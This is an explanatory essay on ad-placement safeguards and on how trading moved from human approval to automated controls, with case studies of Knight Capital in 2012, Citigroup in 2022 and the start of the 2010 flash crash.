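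The result is still plausible, because 388,000 of the sites had produced no clicks, so dropping them would not lose any. Advertisers also seem to expect too many clicks from unfamiliar sites. *Advertiser Learning in Direct Advertising Markets* (Mela, Roos and Sousa, 2023) studied advertisers that buy space at fixed rates instead of by auction. The median advertiser expected 0.177% of views on a new site to lead to a click, about four times the actual rate.

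Within six months, JPMorgan Chase's list had grown from 5,000 to about 10,000 sites, still only 2.5% of the number the bank had originally advertised on, according to Digiday's *JPMorgan Chase has doubled the number of sites it advertises on*. An executive at an ad-buying company suggested that publishers had asked the bank to add them. Somebody therefore has to keep reviewing an inclusion list, which may be hard for a small company. In 2016 only 29% of marketers had taken steps to draw one up, according to Forrester figures that Glaser cites.

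### Who paid for the boycott

Analysts at Nomura Instinet estimated that the boycott could cost Google as much as $750 million, less than 1% of its projected sales for the year. Alphabet's revenue grew 23% in 2017, to $110.9 billion. Another $750 million would have raised that growth by less than one percentage point, so the annual total is too coarse to test the estimate, but it does show that the boycott barely slowed the company. Advertisers that left YouTube could still buy Google's search ads, which brought in far more money.

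Some observers thought the advertisers were partly bargaining. Dan Salmon, an analyst at BMO Capital, said they were legitimately concerned but also saw a chance to gain negotiating power before the spring, when they book much of their advertising. AdExchanger's *Rounding Up The Industry Coverage Of Google’s Brand Safety Fiasco* includes his comments and a report that advertisers really wanted more data from YouTube. They were getting some of it by January 2018, when Google was testing independent reports on YouTube placements from Integral Ad Science, a company that checks where ads appear.

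Bargaining does not fully explain the boycott. Walmart and Johnson & Johnson kept buying ads on YouTube's premium channels, which makes more sense if they were worried about where their ads ran than if they only wanted a discount.

Small creators bore much of the cost. Google said the 2018 requirements would affect "a significant number of channels", while those that remained made up more than 95% of YouTube's reach for advertisers. A gardening channel with 900 subscribers lost all its ad income even if nobody had found anything wrong with its videos, much as a false decline blocks a legitimate card payment.

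Larger creators seem to have done better. In a message quoted by The Outerhaven, YouTube told creators that 2017 had been a tough year, but that the number of channels earning six figures had risen by more than 40%. In 2026 YouTube announced that new channels would need 8,000 hours of viewing, twice the 2018 figure, or 20 million views of short videos in 90 days. The reason it gave was the platform's growth, not advertisers' safety.

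### Later scares and the firms that check placements

In February 2019 Disney, Nestlé and McDonald's suspended their YouTube advertising after a YouTube creator showed their ads running on a video of young girls where pedophiles were posting comments. Google had responded to the 2017 scandal by hiring people and building software to examine pictures and sound, but neither dealt with the comments, according to AdExchanger's *YouTube’s Latest Brand Safety Scare Is Very Different From 2017*.

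Many advertisers also pay outside verification firms, chiefly DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. Their software rates web pages so bidders can avoid the bad ones, and code attached to an ad can check the page again after the bid wins. These ratings are another standing limit, and advertisers rarely see them individually.

Adalytics, a company that audits online advertising, tested how well this works. Its August 2024 report, *“AI” brand safety technology*, documents ads for major brands on pages with titles such as "Decapitation" and "Zoophilia". Many of the ads carried code from the two verification firms. AdExchanger reported that Integral Ad Science had rated pages on Fandom, a site for fan-written encyclopedias, as safe even when the web address contained a racial slur.

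A worse case followed in February 2025. Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* describes ads on imgbb.com, an image-sharing site that hosted what the Canadian Centre for Child Protection believed to be child sexual abuse material. At least 80 advertisers had ads there, according to The Current. Adalytics found the site by accident while studying ads shown to bots, as MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring* explains. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from both verification firms and wrote to Google, Amazon and two industry bodies.

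DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) calls the content abhorrent but disputes the research. The company said Adalytics had not shared its data before publication and had repeatedly misrepresented how DoubleVerify's code works. DoubleVerify later widened its monitoring.

The audits prove that the filters fail, but not how often, because an auditor looking for bad pages will find more of them than a typical campaign's ads would run on. The ad that led Adalytics to the site had loaded for a bot, so perhaps no person saw it. Advertisers would need page-by-page records to measure the failure rate themselves, but the senators said that DoubleVerify generally withholds detailed long-term records from its clients, according to Digiday.

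### The fight over shared standards

Large advertisers also tried to agree on which content was unsuitable for advertising. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, started the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which wrote common definitions of harmful content. Shared definitions spare each advertiser from writing its own and give platforms one set of requirements to meet. But if most large buyers apply the same standard, a platform that falls short can lose much of its income at once, and any bias in the standard affects every buyer that uses it.

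X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several advertisers in 2024. It alleged that they had used GARM to organize an illegal boycott and withhold billions of dollars because they disagreed with X's moderation policies after Elon Musk bought the company. The federation closed GARM within days. Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed the case in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that Boyle ruled X's allegations would not establish an antitrust claim even if they were true, so she did not need to decide whether the advertisers had acted together.

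US regulators took a view closer to X's. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and several states took action against what they called collusion among the largest ad agencies (FTC, 2026). MediaPost reported that all six big agency groups had settled by the end of June.

In July the federation settled with X and agreed not to revive GARM or start anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). X appealed the dismissal of its claims against the advertisers. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department backed the appeal in August. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. They argue that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To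 Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

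## How traders left the path of individual orders

A share dealer who reacts too late to news can lose much more than a late bidder in an ad auction, who only misses the chance to buy one cheap ad view. Until the dealer changes a price that the news has made wrong, other traders can still buy at it. That risk, and a 2005 US rule that favored automatic quotes over manual ones, led traders to stop making decisions about individual orders themselves.

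### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the prices at which people are willing to trade. A small one might look like this:

| Buyers will pay | Shares | Sellers will accept | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 300 | $20.02 | 200 |
| $19.99 | 600 | $20.03 | 500 |

Each entry is a limit order, an order with a price limit. The top row shows the quote, which is the highest bid and the lowest offer. A market order has no price limit and trades at once, so a market order to buy 400 shares would take 200 at $20.02 and 200 at $20.03.

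A market maker is a dealer who posts both a bid and an offer and tries to earn the spread, which is the gap between them. If the bid is $20.00 and the offer is $20.02, the spread is 2 cents. A market maker who buys 100 shares from one customer and sells them to another at those prices earns $2, provided the price doesn't fall before the sale.

### Ten seconds on the trading floor

At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a market maker who also ran the trading in that stock. Many orders reached the specialist through the Display Book. The US regulator of share trading, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes it as an order management and execution system.

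The specialist could announce a new order to the brokers standing nearby, in case one of them could offer a better price. If a broker's customer would sell 400 shares at $20.01, the buyer in the example paid $6 less than at the order book's prices. Otherwise the specialist matched the order with the book or sold shares from the specialist's own account. A market order took about 10 seconds, according to Hendershott and Moulton's *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011).

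A person took part in most trades and sometimes got the customer a better price. But people on the trading floor had an advantage over everyone trading from outside, because they could see and react to orders first.

Electronic markets such as Inet matched orders by computer, with no specialist. They responded quickly but often did not fill the order. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005), which explains the new rules, reports that Inet left unfilled 83% of orders for 5,000 to 9,999 shares in 100 leading Nasdaq stocks, even though these orders were priced to trade immediately. In NYSE stocks, by contrast, large electronic orders were often filled, but at worse prices than the quote.

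### Faster quotes in 2003

The NYSE automated its public quotes before it automated most trades. Specialists had updated the quotes by hand. In early 2003, the exchange began introducing software, a few stocks at a time, that updated a stock's quote whenever its order book changed.

This helped algorithmic trading, in which a program sets the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human intervention. A program that splits a large order into small ones needs the current price before it sends each piece.

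*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, examines whether algorithms improve liquidity, which is how easily and cheaply people can trade. If stocks with more algorithmic trading have lower trading costs, the algorithms may have lowered the costs, or low costs may have attracted the algorithms. The software reached some stocks earlier than others, so the researchers could separate cause from effect by looking for changes that followed its arrival.

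Quoted and effective spreads both narrowed, especially for large companies. The effective spread is twice the distance between a trade's price and the midpoint of the quote. Dealers also lost less to better-informed traders, a problem economists call adverse selection. Hendershott and colleagues conclude that algorithmic trading improved liquidity. Specialists still handled most trades at this time, so the result is more about faster information than about removing people from the trade itself.

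### How the 2005 rule treated human decisions

Under a 1978 arrangement, US exchanges were supposed to avoid trading at a worse price than another exchange was showing. This made fast markets wait for slow ones. Suppose the NYSE floor offered shares at $20.00 and an electronic market offered them at $20.01. A broker who sent an order to the floor might learn 10 seconds later that the $20.00 shares were gone, and by then the electronic price might be $20.04.

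The SEC replaced this arrangement with Rule 611, part of Regulation NMS. Markets now had to have procedures to prevent trades at prices worse than another market's "protected" quote, and only an automated quote could be protected. The text of the rule, published by the SEC (2005), requires a market with an automated quote to do all of the following "immediately and automatically" when an order asks for an instant answer:

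- trade against the quote, up to its full size
- cancel any part of the order that it cannot fill
- tell the sender what happened
- update the quote

Any quote that is not automated is a "manual quotation". The SEC explained that "automatic" allowed no human discretion over an order once it had arrived, so a specialist who approved each trade in half a second would still have had a manual quote.

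Some firms and exchanges asked for a fixed time limit, with suggestions ranging from one second down to 250 milliseconds. The SEC refused because any number might become outdated as systems improved. But it let markets bypass any other market that repeatedly took more than a second to answer, and the floor usually took 10 seconds.

The rule still let people approve trades. In the example, the buyer could send an order to the floor and wait for the $20.00 shares. But other markets could now ignore that offer and trade at $20.01, so a seller who relied on a person risked being passed over despite having the best price. An earlier draft would have given manual quotes some protection by limiting how much worse the other market's price could be. Nearly everyone who commented on it thought manual quotes should have no protection.

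Complying with the rule also required software. Each market had to monitor the others' quotes in real time and program its own systems to respect them. In one of the SEC's examples, a customer wants to sell 9,400 shares at once, and the broker has to send orders to three markets simultaneously, which a clerk with a telephone could not do before the prices changed.

### The Hybrid Market

The NYSE wanted its quotes to be protected without closing its floor, so it designed the Hybrid Market, which combined automatic trading with the floor auction. The SEC approved it in March 2006. The exchange expanded its system for automatic trades and let specialists write algorithms to quote and trade for them, according to Investment Executive. Customers could still choose the floor auction. The SEC (2006) expected the algorithms to let specialists meet their obligations to the market automatically.

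The NYSE's own results for the first 109 stocks, up to 30 October, show how quickly people left ordinary trades. Investment Executive reported them:

| | Before | Hybrid Market |
|---|---|---|
| Trades executed automatically | 29% | 91% |
| Share volume executed automatically | 18.5% | 80% |
| Shares available at the best prices | 7,998 | 11,379 |
| Quoted spread, in hundredths of a percent | 16.23 | 14.16 |

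The 9% of trades that still involved the floor accounted for 20% of the shares, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as automatic trades. Before the change, they were less than twice as large. People had apparently kept handling the orders for which finding a better price was worth the most.

The narrower quoted spread is a poor guide to what customers paid, because floor brokers had often given them better prices than the quote. According to Investment Executive, the exchange later acknowledged that effective spreads had widened slightly. Hendershott and Moulton also found that the Hybrid Market made immediate trading more expensive, because dealers lost more to better-informed traders, but that prices became more accurate in return. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, a working paper on the same change, likewise found that trading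 costs rose, and that cooperation on the floor declined. Unlike Hendershott and Moulton, it found that short-term price swings increased.

Automation lowered trading costs in 2003 but raised them in 2006, probably because the two changes helped different people. Automatic quotes gave everyone fresher prices. The Hybrid Market cut the time it took to trade against a dealer's quote from 10 seconds to less than one, which left dealers less time to correct outdated prices.

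Keeping people nearby may also have had a benefit that average costs don't show. In *Blended Automation*, a study of the NYSE's automation from 2003 to 2012, Beunza and Millo (2015) use the brief market collapse of May 2010 to argue that a design is more resilient when it preserves the relationships among people on the floor.

### What an outdated price costs

Suppose a dealer bids $20.00 and offers 1,000 shares at $20.02. News then raises the value of a share from $20.01 to $20.11. Anyone who buys the 1,000 shares before the dealer cancels the offer gains 9 cents a share, or $90, at the dealer's expense. An ordinary sale of 1,000 shares earns the dealer half the spread, or $10, so the loss on one stale quote equals the profit from nine ordinary sales.

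Dealers can protect themselves with a wider spread. Let *s* be half the spread, *J* the size of the price jump, and *q* the share of the dealer's trades that take place at a stale price. An ordinary trade earns *s* per share and a stale one loses *J* − *s*, so the dealer breaks even when

(1 − *q*)*s* = *q*(*J* − *s*)

which simplifies to

*s* = *qJ*

With jumps of 10 cents, the full spread has to be:

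| Trades at a stale price | Spread needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 cent |
| 10% | 2 cents |
| 20% | 4 cents |

A slow dealer who needs 4 cents will lose ordinary customers to a fast rival who needs only 1 cent. When news arrives, the rival cancels its quote, leaving the slow dealer's as the best price. Most of the slow dealer's trades are then mistakes, which pushes *q* toward 100%, and no reasonable spread can cover the losses.

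Suppose the slow dealer's firm requires a person to approve every price change, and each approval takes 20 seconds. Everyone who sees the news then has 20 seconds to take the $90. The firm could reduce this risk by letting software cancel quotes without approval and requiring approval only for new ones. But it would then have no quote for 20 seconds after every price change, and in an active stock it would hardly trade.

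Being as fast as everyone else does not solve the problem either. Suppose the dealer tries to cancel its offer while five other firms try to buy, and all six react equally quickly to the news. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the dealer gets there first only one time in six and loses an average of $75. Becoming slightly faster than the rest would save the dealer that $75, or raise another firm's average gain from $15 to $90. All six therefore have a reason to buy faster equipment, but once they all have it, each again wins only one race in six.

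### Races lasting millionths of a second

Ordinary market records make these races hard to study because they show who traded but not who tried and failed. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The 2.2 billion messages covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and every stock in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* summarizes the design.

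In the shares of each company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, trading firms raced each other about once a minute, or roughly 500 times a trading day. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. At least 25,000 races of that length could run one after another in the quarter of a second that a person needs to react. Races made up about 20% of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

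The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change), so the $90 example is much more dramatic than a typical race. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points (0.005%) of the value they trade, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. They calculate that the cost of liquidity would be 17% lower without these races. They put the total cost at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, but this figure is less certain than the London ones because it assumes that other markets resemble London in 2015.

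Defenders of automation can fairly reply that 0.5 basis points is small compared with the total cost of trading. The SEC's 2005 document cites an estimate that large investors paid an average of 55 basis points to trade NYSE stocks in late 2003, including the effect of their own orders on the price. If automation saved them even a few basis points, they are better off than they were with hand-typed quotes, despite the races.

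Both sides can be right, since they are talking about different gains in speed. Every trader got better information when software took over updating the quotes that specialists used to type. Shortening a race from 10 millionths of a second to 5 millionths mostly changes which of the six firms wins, and the firms have to recover the cost of the equipment from someone. Exchanges could reduce the reward for speed, for example by grouping orders into batches or slightly delaying some orders.

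The legal pressure for automatic quotes may soon end. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, arguing that it had raised costs and helped to split trading among too many exchanges. The repeal would also remove the related definitions, including those of automated and manual quotes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that an SEC official expects the repeal in the first quarter of 2027. Paul Atkins, who now leads the SEC, voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005.

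Repealing the trade-through rule is unlikely to bring people back into individual trades. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argues that the rule is unnecessary partly because markets are now "highly automated, interconnected, fast, and competitive". A dealer who waited for human approval would lose money on stale quotes with or without the rule.

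### What traders decide now

The share of trading that algorithms do is harder to measure than the share that exchanges execute automatically. When a customer presses a button to buy 100 shares, the exchange completes the trade without human help, but a person still made the decision. The NYSE's 91% figure includes trades like that. The London races, which no person could have deliberately joined, made up a fifth of the volume, so that is a rough minimum for the algorithms' share there.

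Investors and traders still make the larger decisions. In one of the SEC's examples from 2005, a customer wants to buy 100,000 shares at the average price between the market's opening and 1 p.m., weighted by the number of shares traded at each price. The customer chooses the stock, amount, period and benchmark, and a broker accepts the order before trading starts. Software can then split the order into small purchases that follow the market's volume through the morning.

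If each purchase is for 200 shares, the program makes 500 of them in three and a half hours, or one every 25 seconds. A person who took 20 seconds to approve each purchase could barely keep up, and the price might change during each approval. The main obstacle to human approval here is the cost of labor. The customer loses little by leaving the individual purchases to software, because the result is easy to check at 1 p.m. If the broker has promised the average price, which is $19.90 in the SEC's example, and its software paid $19.92, the broker loses $2,000 and has good reason to examine the program.

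A market maker's staff decide which stocks to quote, how wide the spread should be, and how many shares the firm may hold. They might cap the holding at 5,000 shares and have the program lower both its bid and its offer by a cent once the firm owns 4,000, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers. During the day they watch positions and profits, and change the settings or stop the program if something looks wrong. They don't see an individual order before it goes out, so the firm relies on pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market.

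## Automatic limits on orders and the people who watch them

A trading program can send thousands of orders before a person has read one. Pre-trade controls do part of the job of the person who used to approve orders, but they can only check numbers, not whether a trade makes sense.

### The checks an order meets

Suppose a market maker's program wants to buy 200 shares at about $20 each, or $4,000 in all. The firm's software might apply limits like these, with numbers made up for the example:

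| Check | Example limit | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 5% from the current price | A bid of $200 instead of $20 |
| Maximum size | 10,000 shares | 200,000 shares instead of 200 |
| Maximum value | $250,000 | 5,000 shares of a $400 stock |
| Credit or capital limit | $5 million of total exposure | Thousands of small orders that add up |
| Duplicate check | 10 identical orders a second | A program stuck in a loop |
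| Message limit | 2,000 messages a second | A program that keeps sending and canceling |

The price, size and value checks look at one order at a time, so a faulty program can keep passing them. If it sent 1,500 different $4,000 orders a second, it would buy $6 million of stock every second, but the capital limit would stop it in less than one second.

The capital limit has to count orders that have not traded yet. If the software counts only completed trades, a program that holds $4.9 million of stock and has another $3 million of buy orders open is under its limit. If all the open orders trade, it will hold $7.9 million.

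A firm can enforce a limit with a hard block, which rejects the order outright, or a soft block, which shows a warning that the trader can override. Soft blocks exist because some unusual orders are genuine. A fund may intend to sell 200,000 shares, and rejecting its order would be like a false decline of a card payment.

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and stops its systems from sending new ones. It cannot undo completed trades, so a firm that uses it late still owns whatever its program has bought.

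### Who sets the limits

The US SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers when they let customers send orders directly to the market and when they trade with their own money (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010).

The broker must have controls designed to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch probable mistakes, such as duplicate orders and orders with an extreme price or size. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

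The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticizes brokers that let an exchange set their financial limits or that use another company's checks without understanding how they work.

The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Article 15 requires price collars and limits on order value, order size and the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that automatically switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions. Only a designated employee can switch the system on again.

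Electronic trading still requires human approval in advance, but only when a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked. The firm's risk staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. Firms can override a block only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances.

Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders. The firm must also know which program and which trader or client sent each order. Otherwise, it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty program. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or always be able to contact someone who does.

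### Five seconds to raise an alarm

RTS 6 also requires people to watch the trading as it happens. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk team that does not report to that trader. Their software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. People must then respond "as soon as possible", but the European Commission set no fixed time limit.

The faulty program in the example would buy $30 million of stock in the five seconds allowed for the alert to appear. If a person then took 20 seconds to read it and press the kill switch, the total would reach $150 million, or 30 times the capital limit. Monitoring can shorten an accident, but a firm needs an automatic block to cap its losses at a chosen amount.

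### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, was already subject to the market access rule when its software failed. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code for it. The code ran on Knight's order router, which splits each customer order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused an order setting, called a flag, that had once switched on Power Peg, so that it would switch on the new code instead. This would work only if someone had removed the old code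 from every server.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. If anything then switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

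The first signs of trouble were automatic emails that Knight's system began sending staff at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. They mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Staff had plenty of time to act on the warning, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts or given anyone the job of checking them, and employees generally did not read them.

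When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent orders without stopping. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It had no alarms and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight was adding an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second, so a working block at $2 million could have stopped the orders within about a second.

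Knight's technology staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably because they suspected it was the cause. This made the problem worse, because the reused flag now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for when employees should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

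By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. The orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

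Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the servers could have prevented the accident. Knight already had an automatic stop for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it also knew how to build one.

Knight had received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

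### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The mistake at Citigroup's London broker began with a person. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, describes it minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024).

On a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so this created an order to sell about $444 billion of shares.

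The trader did check the total, but the field that normally showed it depended on a price feed that was not working. The software used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of large British financial firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them without reading the full list. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but because price data was missing, it displayed a message that the total could not be found.

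A final window then gave the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The FCA traced what happened to the basket, with amounts rounded:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
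| No check suspended the order | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic checks and rejections stopped about 94% of the basket by value. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the rest, largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. This left time for someone to notice the mistake, though the trader hadn't chosen the algorithm as a safety measure.

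The people responsible for monitoring these orders did not notice the problem. The team that normally watched them had handed over to another team at 8:48 because of planned leave. The trading system produced 284 alerts about the orders' size within six seconds of receiving them, but the covering team did not pass the alerts on. When share prices fell, its members called other trading desks and checked news services to find out why.

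The PRA found that a separate risk team used software that hid 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received. That team emailed the covering team at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order, and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 on a different screen showing the bank's overall exposure. The exposure should have been about $1.1 billion positive, but it was $800 million negative and growing. After several attempts, the trader canceled the orders at 9:10:30. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

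The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early.

According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole accident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but nobody had added one in London. The existing limits were loose. The hard block for a single stock was $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the entire intended basket. In March 2020 Citigroup had also raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price move to 15%, because markets were unstable at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed that change until after the accident.

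Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, cut the single-stock limit to $250 million and returned the price check to 5%. These changes would stop another $444 billion order, but an extra zero that turned $58 million into $580 million would probably still trigger only a soft warning.

### Why the smaller mistake cost more

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
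| Original mistake | Old code left on one server | Amount typed into the wrong field |
| Early warning | 97 emails | 711 messages in one window |
| Time until the orders stopped | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Unwanted positions or sales | $6.65 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |
| Fines | $12 million | £61.6 million |

Knight lost nearly ten times as much on 212 small customer orders as Citigroup lost on a $444 billion typing error. Citigroup had blocks between the error and the market that worked automatically. Knight checked orders entering its router but did not adequately check those leaving it, so the fault occurred after orders had passed most of its checks.

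Citigroup's trader also had an easier problem to diagnose, because the trader knew which order was open and could cancel it. Knight's unwanted trades went into an account that mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. RTS 6 addresses this problem by requiring every order to be traceable to a program and a trader or client, but that rule did not exist in 2012.

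In both cases, warnings that depended on people failed even though they had enough time to read the warnings. At Knight, nobody was responsible for the emails. At Citigroup, hundreds of messages arrived together, and one click dismissed all the soft ones. The bank already knew that its alerts were hard to use. The PRA reported that after a $2.7 million trading loss in 2018, the bank's review concluded that the monitoring system should rank alerts by size.

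The Citigroup case also suggests that prior approval is not a reliable safeguard, because a person approved the sale after a window had shown its value as $196 billion. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, states in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm whose software sets the price, timing or size of an order is still doing algorithmic trading even if a trader authorizes the order before it goes out. The firm therefore still needs the automatic controls.

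### Limits that nobody maintains

More recent reviews suggest that most firms now have these controls but some neglect them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server so that an order over the limit could not leave the firm. But at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The quality of testing also varied. The FCA required two of the ten firms to give formal assurances of progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

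ESMA reached a similar conclusion from an EU-wide review in 2024. It started the review after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, presumably the one that coincided with Citigroup's sales. It found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

Banks may have further to go than the trading firms in the FCA's sample. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the FCA told wholesale banks in November 2026 to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls. It had found failures that left monitoring gaps undetected and led to unintended trading positions.

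The US broker Cowen and its successor, TD Securities (USA), had inadequate controls against mistaken orders from November 2021 to April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. One control compared an order's size with the stock's average daily trading volume over the previous 20 days. The firm had set the limit at 500%, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, so if a stock usually traded a million shares a day, this check would accept a single order for five million. The firm later lowered the limit to 30%, or 300,000 shares in the same example.

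Until July 2025 the firm also had no proper system for reviewing the soft blocks that its traders overrode, so it could not easily tell whether they were using their judgment or just clicking through the warnings. TD Securities agreed to pay $85,000, or $225,000 including a similar case. The larger sum is about what Knight lost every 1.3 seconds. In September 2023 Cowen had settled with four self-regulatory organizations over the same volume limit and unreviewed overrides. It told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but FindKnowDo reports that it did not fix them.

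## Trading halts and deliberate delays

A firm's pre-trade controls check only its own orders, so a market can collapse while every firm stays within its limits. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices crashed and recovered within about half an hour, and a five-second trading halt on one exchange may have helped end the fall. US exchanges have since added longer halts that give people time to act. One exchange also delays orders, but too briefly for a person to notice.

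### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed began selling E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been falling all day on bad news from Europe. The company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

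Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell about 1,800 in the next. If traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, it would try to sell about 3,600, even if no new investors were buying.

High-frequency traders, ordinary investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also sold shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Then the buyers withdrew, and by 2:45:28 the E-mini order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount that morning. In the last half second the E-mini dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Senate testimony by Duffy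 (2010), chairman of the exchange's owner.

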